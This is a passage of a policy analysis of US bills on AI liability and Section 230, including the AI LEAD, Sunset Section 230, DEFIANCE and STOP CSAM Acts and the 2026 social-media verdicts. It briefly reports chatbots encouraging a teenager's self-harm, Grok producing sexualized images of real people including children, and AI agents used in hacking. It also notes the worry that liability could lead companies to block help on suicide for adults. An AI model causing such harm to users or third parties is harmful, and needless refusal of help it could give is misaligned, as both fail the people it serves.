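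Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill would have removed a defense for AI companies without creating a new right to sue, so an injured person would still have needed a claim under some other law. Senator Josh Hawley's office nevertheless promised in a press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), that the bill would empower people to sue AI companies. The AI LEAD Act would create such a claim but leave the defense in place.

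The think tank R Street, the American Civil Liberties Union and several other groups opposed the carve-out in a joint letter that December. Their main complaint, as the R Street Institute (2023) published it, was that the word "involves" reached far beyond chatbots that defame people:

- If a musician wrote libelous lyrics and used an AI tool to sing them, the toolmaker would lose its protection although the musician wrote every word.
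- A website that used a language model to moderate posts would lose its main protection for those decisions. It would keep a separate one for removals in good faith, but that is harder to establish early in a case.
- The bill stripped protection from services but not from users. If Section 230 does cover AI output, someone who tricked ChatGPT into a libel and reposted it would be safe while OpenAI was not.

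These are good objections to the drafting. The letter goes too far when it suggests that offering predictive text could expose a platform to liability for all its users' posts, because the conduct behind each claim would still have to involve the AI tool. Congress could avoid most of these problems by removing protection only where the service's own AI generated the unlawful part of the content. That would also preserve protection for ordinary hosting and moderation.

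The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The idea came back in the House in December 2025 with the Deepfake Liability Act. That bill would exempt AI-generated content from Section 230, according to the summary *Deepfake Liability Act* from the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-entertainment trade group.

Carson told the senators that legislation from Hawley and Durbin would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, but no such bill appears to exist. He most likely confused the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Durbin sponsor but which doesn't mention Section 230, with the 2023 carve-out, which fits his description but came from Hawley and Blumenthal. Hawley and Durbin also both sponsor the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the whole law, and the STOP CSAM Act, which is about child sexual abuse material.

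His underlying advice still makes sense. He thought the statute's text was already clear but wanted Congress to confirm it, because *Zeran* had shown how far a court can stretch Section 230 when Congress leaves a question open.

### Objections to the AI LEAD Act, and where it stands

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects to the breadth of the term "harm". It also objects that companies would spend time and money making their tools safer, when it thinks the US needs those resources to keep its lead in AI. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* had made a similar argument about the global race against the 2023 carve-out. Durbin wants companies to spend more on safety, so the disagreement is over whether that spending would prevent enough harm to be worth the cost. Neither Reason, a libertarian magazine,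 nor the bill's supporters offer an estimate.

Reason also points out that the free speech rights of AI companies are unsettled. The bill's findings state that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but Congress can't settle a constitutional question by declaration. This matters most for emotional distress claims. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or a broken promise, but a cautious company might keep its AI from discussing suicide or abuse at all, even with adults who would benefit.

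The sponsors' promise of "more predictable legal outcomes" is also doubtful. Compliance with safety regulations would count in a developer's favor but would not protect it from liability. States could keep or pass stronger protections, since the Act would displace state law only where the two conflict. This would be good for injured people, but companies would still face different rules from state to state.

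The bill preserves state law, which conflicts with the White House's approach. *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026), from Senator Edward Markey's office, opposes a framework President Trump released in March 2026 that calls on Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Carson argued that blocking state law without a federal replacement would amount to a new immunity and repeat the mistake of Section 230. He is right if the block covers ordinary injury law, but if it covered only state rules written specifically for AI, families could still sue for negligence.

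Durbin does not appear to have taken a public position in 2026 on blocking state AI laws or on a new immunity for AI companies. The clause in his bill that keeps stronger state laws is the best guide to his view. His clearest statement on liability that year was about social media. On March 25, after juries in New Mexico and California had found social media companies liable, he urged Congress to end Section 230, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026).

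The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracking page, shows no votes, but it lists Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, as co-sponsors since March 18, 2026. Another tracker, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025 as the latest action. In April 2026 the same committee unanimously approved a narrower bill of Hawley's that would keep minors off companion chatbots, Whitford (2026) reported. Its members were evidently more willing to restrict children's use of chatbots than to pass a liability law covering nearly all software that makes predictions.

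Other liability proposals have since drawn attention:

- Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI developers in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described it as aimed at "catastrophic risks", which would not obviously help a family like the Raines. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
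- Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1. Hawley again called AI "a product", but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make developers liable for reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care.
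- Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

If Congress doesn't pass the AI LEAD Act by January 3, 2027, the bill will expire with the current Congress. Durbin's term ends the same day, so Hawley, Welch or another senator would have to reintroduce it.

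## The Sunset Section 230 Act: what repeal would change for AI harms

Durbin's AI LEAD Act would create a new right to sue but leave Section 230 in place. His Sunset Section 230 Act would repeal Section 230 without creating a new right to sue. It grew out of work with Lindsey Graham that began while Durbin chaired the Judiciary Committee and Graham was its senior Republican.

Graham was at first keener on repeal than Durbin. He had proposed a similar repeal in 2020 to give Congress "two years to find an acceptable alternative", according to The Verge's *Lawmakers are trying to repeal Section 230 again*. In May 2024, Durbin said only that the law "needs to be repealed or dramatically changed", according to Communications Daily's *House Commerce Hears Section 230 Proposal as Senate Judiciary Eyes Parallel Effort* (2024). That month, the two senators planned to ask the Senate to pass two narrower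 child-safety bills by unanimous consent, after a failed attempt in March. Meanwhile, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Commerce Committee had drafted a bill that would end Section 230 in 2025.

By February 2025 Durbin had settled on repeal. A Senate Judiciary Committee press release announced that he, Graham and four other senators would introduce a two-year sunset of Section 230 that week, but they took ten more months. The Sunset Section 230 Act, S. 3546, is dated December 17, 2025, and was announced the next day. By then it had ten sponsors, five from each party.

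### What the bill would repeal

The U.S. Senate bill repeals Section 230 entirely, effective two years after enactment. Most of the remaining text updates other federal laws that refer to Section 230. At least one of these edits has a practical effect, because it removes a rule that bars US courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230.

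The bill doesn't mention AI or replace Section 230 with anything. It also has no renewal procedure, although the word "sunset" may suggest one. Congress would have to pass a new law to keep any of the protection.

Like Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 carve-out, repeal would remove a defense without creating a right to sue. The First Amendment would still limit claims under other laws. Courts would also have to decide when an online service is liable for its users' posts, a question they have mostly avoided since 1996. They might hold a service liable only if it knew about a post, as they do with booksellers. But the bill wouldn't stop a court from following the Prodigy ruling and treating a service as a publisher because it moderates.

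Unlike the AI LEAD Act, S. 3546 has no clause that covers past harm. Courts usually presume that a new law doesn't make people liable for what they did earlier, so companies would probably keep their protection for conduct before the repeal took effect.

Durbin supports the bill mainly because it would put pressure on tech companies. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from his office, he said it would force them "to come to the table" and, if they refused, "open the courtroom to victims". Richard Blumenthal said more bluntly that companies could "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose" their "absolute immunity forever".

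This could work if the sponsors agreed on reforms, but they don't seem to. Durbin wants platforms to do more about dangerous posts. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backs the bill partly because she thinks companies use Section 230 to "censor conservative voices". A replacement that rewarded platforms for removing more posts would suit Durbin but probably not Blackburn. If Congress couldn't agree on a replacement within two years, full repeal would happen by default, even if most members didn't want it.

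### Deepfakes and the DEFIANCE Act

The sponsors' case for S. 3546 is about social media. Durbin's announcement brings up AI only in a background paragraph on deepfakes, which describes another of his bills, the DEFIANCE Act. *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025), from Sen. Lindsey Graham's office, makes the same case for repeal without that paragraph. The clearest link to AI companies came from a supporter, Kristin Bride, the mother whom Durbin had described in 2023. In a statement that Issue One published, she thanked the sponsors for a bill to hold "social media and AI companies accountable".

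Federal law already lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that law to what the bill's text calls "digital forgeries" of a sexual nature. Victims could sue individuals who knowingly produce or distribute a forgery, solicit and receive one, or possess one with intent to distribute it. They could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images*.

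That headline overstates the bill. The Riverfront Times reports that the bill would make the people who create and share deepfakes liable, but not platforms, and would leave Section 230 intact. To sue an AI company under the bill, a victim would at least have to argue that the company "knowingly" produced a picture that its system generated automatically for a user.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, but it stalled in the House. Durbin won unanimous consent for it again on January 13, 2026, while X faced intense criticism over sexualized pictures of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. He told Axios that such imagery "has exploded on X with Grok, claiming countless victims", and that leaving AI unregulated "puts us all at risk" (*Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill*, 2026).

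But the bill he was promoting would mainly help those victims sue the people who had asked Grok for the pictures. That may explain why OpenAI was comfortable endorsing it later in 2026. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the bill "a way to hold people to account". Durbin said victims should be able to "sue the perpetrators".

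Aikey (2026) supports the Act but warns that victims may struggle to use it because deepfake makers can be anonymous. A victim who can't identify the maker may want to sue the company that built the tool or the platform that spread the picture, and Section 230 treats the two very differently.

### Three harms under four versions of the law

What repeal would change depends mostly on who made the harmful content. Consider three cases:

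- A chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself.
- A man uses a separate app to make a sexual deepfake of a former colleague, then posts it on a social network.
- A social network's own image generator makes the same deepfake at his request and publishes it on the network.

| | Present law | AI LEAD Act alone | Repeal alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | State claims against the maker; Section 230 probably doesn't apply | Adds a federal claim; the maker can still try Section 230 | State claims; no Section 230 defense | State and federal claims; no Section 230 defense |
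| Deepfake that a user posts | Claims against the man and perhaps the app's developer; the network is protected | Adds a federal claim against the developer; the network is still protected | State claims against the network become possible | Federal claim against the developer; state claims against the network |
| Deepfake from the network's own generator | State claims against the company; Section 230 is open to dispute | Adds a federal claim; the dispute remains | State claims; the dispute ends | State and federal claims; the dispute ends |

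For the chatbot, the AI LEAD Act would matter more than repeal. Even people who want to keep Section 230 now tend to accept that it doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Lima-Strong (2026), *Transcript*, records two opponents of repeal taking that view at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that March: Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, and Daphne Keller, a Stanford platform-law specialist and former Google lawyer. If they are right, repeal would spare the teenager's family an argument it would probably win anyway. If an appeals court sided with Jess Miers instead, repeal would matter much more.

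Repeal would matter most for deepfakes that users post. Brad Carson, who does not want Section 230 to cover generative AI, told the same hearing that an AI image someone makes and then posts on Facebook "is clearly covered by Section 230 today". Section 230 protects the network because the network didn't make the image, whether or not AI was used. Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required social networks to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. But the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, and the Act does not let victims sue networks that ignore it.

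The AI LEAD Act would help the former colleague only against the app's developer. She could argue, for instance, that a reasonably designed app would not have undressed a real person. That would help her little if the developer has disappeared or has no money. If the network used an AI system to recommend the picture to other people, it could still raise Section 230 as a defense to a claim about the recommendation.

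After repeal, she could sue the network under state law, perhaps arguing that it knew about the picture and carelessly left it up. She could still lose, since states differ on privacy and negligence and few courts have had to decide what a host owes the victim of someone else's post. But she would at least be suing a company that she can find and that can pay.

A social network's own AI image generator falls in between. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Carson about Grok putting a person's face on a naked body. Carson said that Elon Musk "probably has some 230 immunity for that", since he owns both Grok and X, and called it an interesting legal question. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony that an AI system's output is not third-party content. The ruling in *Bouck v. Meta*, on AI-written advertisements, also favors the victim, because the company's own tool made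 the unlawful part. X could answer that the user thought of the picture and that X only published it, but repeal would remove the immunity this defense relies on.

Repeal would probably help less in the Grok episode that Durbin cited in January than when someone copies a Grok picture to another company's network, because Section 230 fully protects that network.

Durbin's STOP CSAM Act would address part of this gap while leaving the rest of Section 230 in place. According to the Medill News Service, it would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material and require large technology companies to report on safety every year. Josh Hawley, its co-sponsor, says it "pierces the 230 immunity shield". If the deepfake showed a real child, the family could probably sue under the bill, because federal law already treats some altered images of identifiable children as abuse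 material. The bill wouldn't help the former colleague, because she is an adult.

### The case against repeal

Farid Johnson told the Commerce Committee that repeal would do little about the speech that worries people most. The First Amendment protects most hateful or sensational posts, so platforms could carry them even without Section 230. Like Alexandra Reeve Givens in 2023, she expected platforms to delete whatever might get them sued, especially accusations against named people, including true ones. If a woman posts that her boss harassed her and the boss threatens to sue the platform, it can't easily find out who is right, so it would probably delete the post.

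Keller offered some evidence for this from copyright law, which already gives platforms a reason to act on complaints. Platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints from governments and from companies targeting competitors, and they have strong incentives simply to comply.

The objection is much weaker against a claim over a sexual deepfake. A network may have trouble telling whether a picture is fake or whether the person agreed to it, but the public rarely loses anything important when the network deletes one by mistake. But S. 3546 would also remove the protection for restaurant reviews, political accusations and everything else that users post. Most of the harm to speech would come from cases that have nothing to do with AI.

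Opponents also worry about small companies. NetChoice, a technology industry group, says Section 230 gives "businesses of all sizes" the certainty they need to host different views, Roll Call reports. Keller gave the example of Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube and went bankrupt while winning a copyright lawsuit. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so the example shows how expensive litigation can be rather than what repeal would do. Small services can also be dangerous. At the House hearing in May 2024, the victims' lawyer Carrie Goldberg described Omegle, a site run by one person that had connected adults with children streaming sexual content.

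Some of Durbin's allies don't want full repeal either. Issue One, which had endorsed the AI LEAD Act, welcomed S. 3546 but called for "targeted and surgical reform". Dick Gephardt, a former House majority leader who regrets voting for Section 230, said in the group's statement that he wanted to work with the sponsors on a new version of the law. Matthew Bergman, whose law firm represents families suing social media and chatbot companies, told the Commerce Committee, "I don't favor the repeal". He wants courts to read Section 230 more narrowly so that his clients' claims about design can go ahead.

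The sponsors reply that other industries already face lawsuits. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said parents should be able to sue these companies as they could over "nearly any other product". Blackburn told the Commerce hearing that the companies had shown they wouldn't police themselves. Blumenthal accused them of supporting reform in public while their lobbyists fought it in private.

Recent history gives that last complaint some support. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill to impose a basic duty of care on platforms, but the House never voted on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee has twice approved the STOP CSAM Act unanimously, but the full Senate hasn't voted on it. Durbin understandably concluded that narrow bills need the threat of repeal behind them. But Congress would first have to pass the sunset bill, which has far less support than the narrow bills.

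For AI harms, a narrower amendment could achieve most of what repeal would. Congress could let victims sue a network that leaves up a sexual deepfake after receiving notice, and could state that Section 230 doesn't cover what a company's own AI generates. These changes would help in all three cases and leave the woman's post about her boss protected.

### The 2026 verdicts and the bill's prospects

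The Commerce Committee, which has to act on S. 3546 first, held a hearing on March 18, 2026, at which senators from both parties largely agreed that repeal was the wrong answer, though many wanted changes. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee and had once called for total repeal, now said it would lead platforms "to engage in more censorship" to avoid lawsuits. Brian Schatz, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "preposterous" to treat the law as untouchable.

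Two juries found against social media companies within days of each other. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of children, and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. won $6 million from Meta and YouTube over designs the jury found negligent. Durbin responded by calling for an end to Section 230. He said the verdicts showed that "Big Tech has become Big Tobacco", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Statement On California Jury Ruling Against Meta, YouTube In Landmark Trial*. At a later press conference with Hawley, he said "the dam is breaking" and predicted more such lawsuits.

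The verdicts only partly support his conclusion. Both plaintiffs won while Section 230 was in force, so some claims about a company's own conduct can already reach a jury. Others still fail. Bergman told the Commerce Committee about a 12-year-old girl whom Snapchat's friend recommendations had connected with a man who raped her. Her lawyers argued that this was also a design failure, but the court dismissed the case, so repeal would help people like her more than people like K.G.M.

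Durbin kept pressing for a vote at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the verdicts, where he proposed calling the technology executives back to testify and urged the Senate to debate the child-safety bills on the floor. "Before we have another hearing to discuss it, let's do something about it," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Protecting Kids Online*.

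S. 3546 has not advanced. Quiver Quantitative's tracking page, *S. 3546*, showed no new sponsors by June 2026 and no action since the day the bill was introduced. When a reporter asked Blumenthal that spring about its chances in committee, he said he would like to see a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, reach the floor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports that the committee later approved that bill and one on chatbots. The repeal bill also lost its lead sponsor when Graham died on July 11, according to *Statement from the Office of U.S. Senator Lindsey Graham* (2026).

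Congress returned in November with several AI safety bills unfinished, according to PYMNTS's *Lame Duck Congress Faces Deadline on Cybersecurity and AI Safety Bills* (2026). S. 3546, which still appears to be in committee, will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it first, as will the AI LEAD, DEFIANCE and STOP CSAM Acts. If S. 3546 expires, another sponsor would have to reintroduce it. The DEFIANCE Act is the closest to becoming law, since it needs only a House vote and the president's signature, but if the House doesn't act in time, the Senate will have to pass it a third time.
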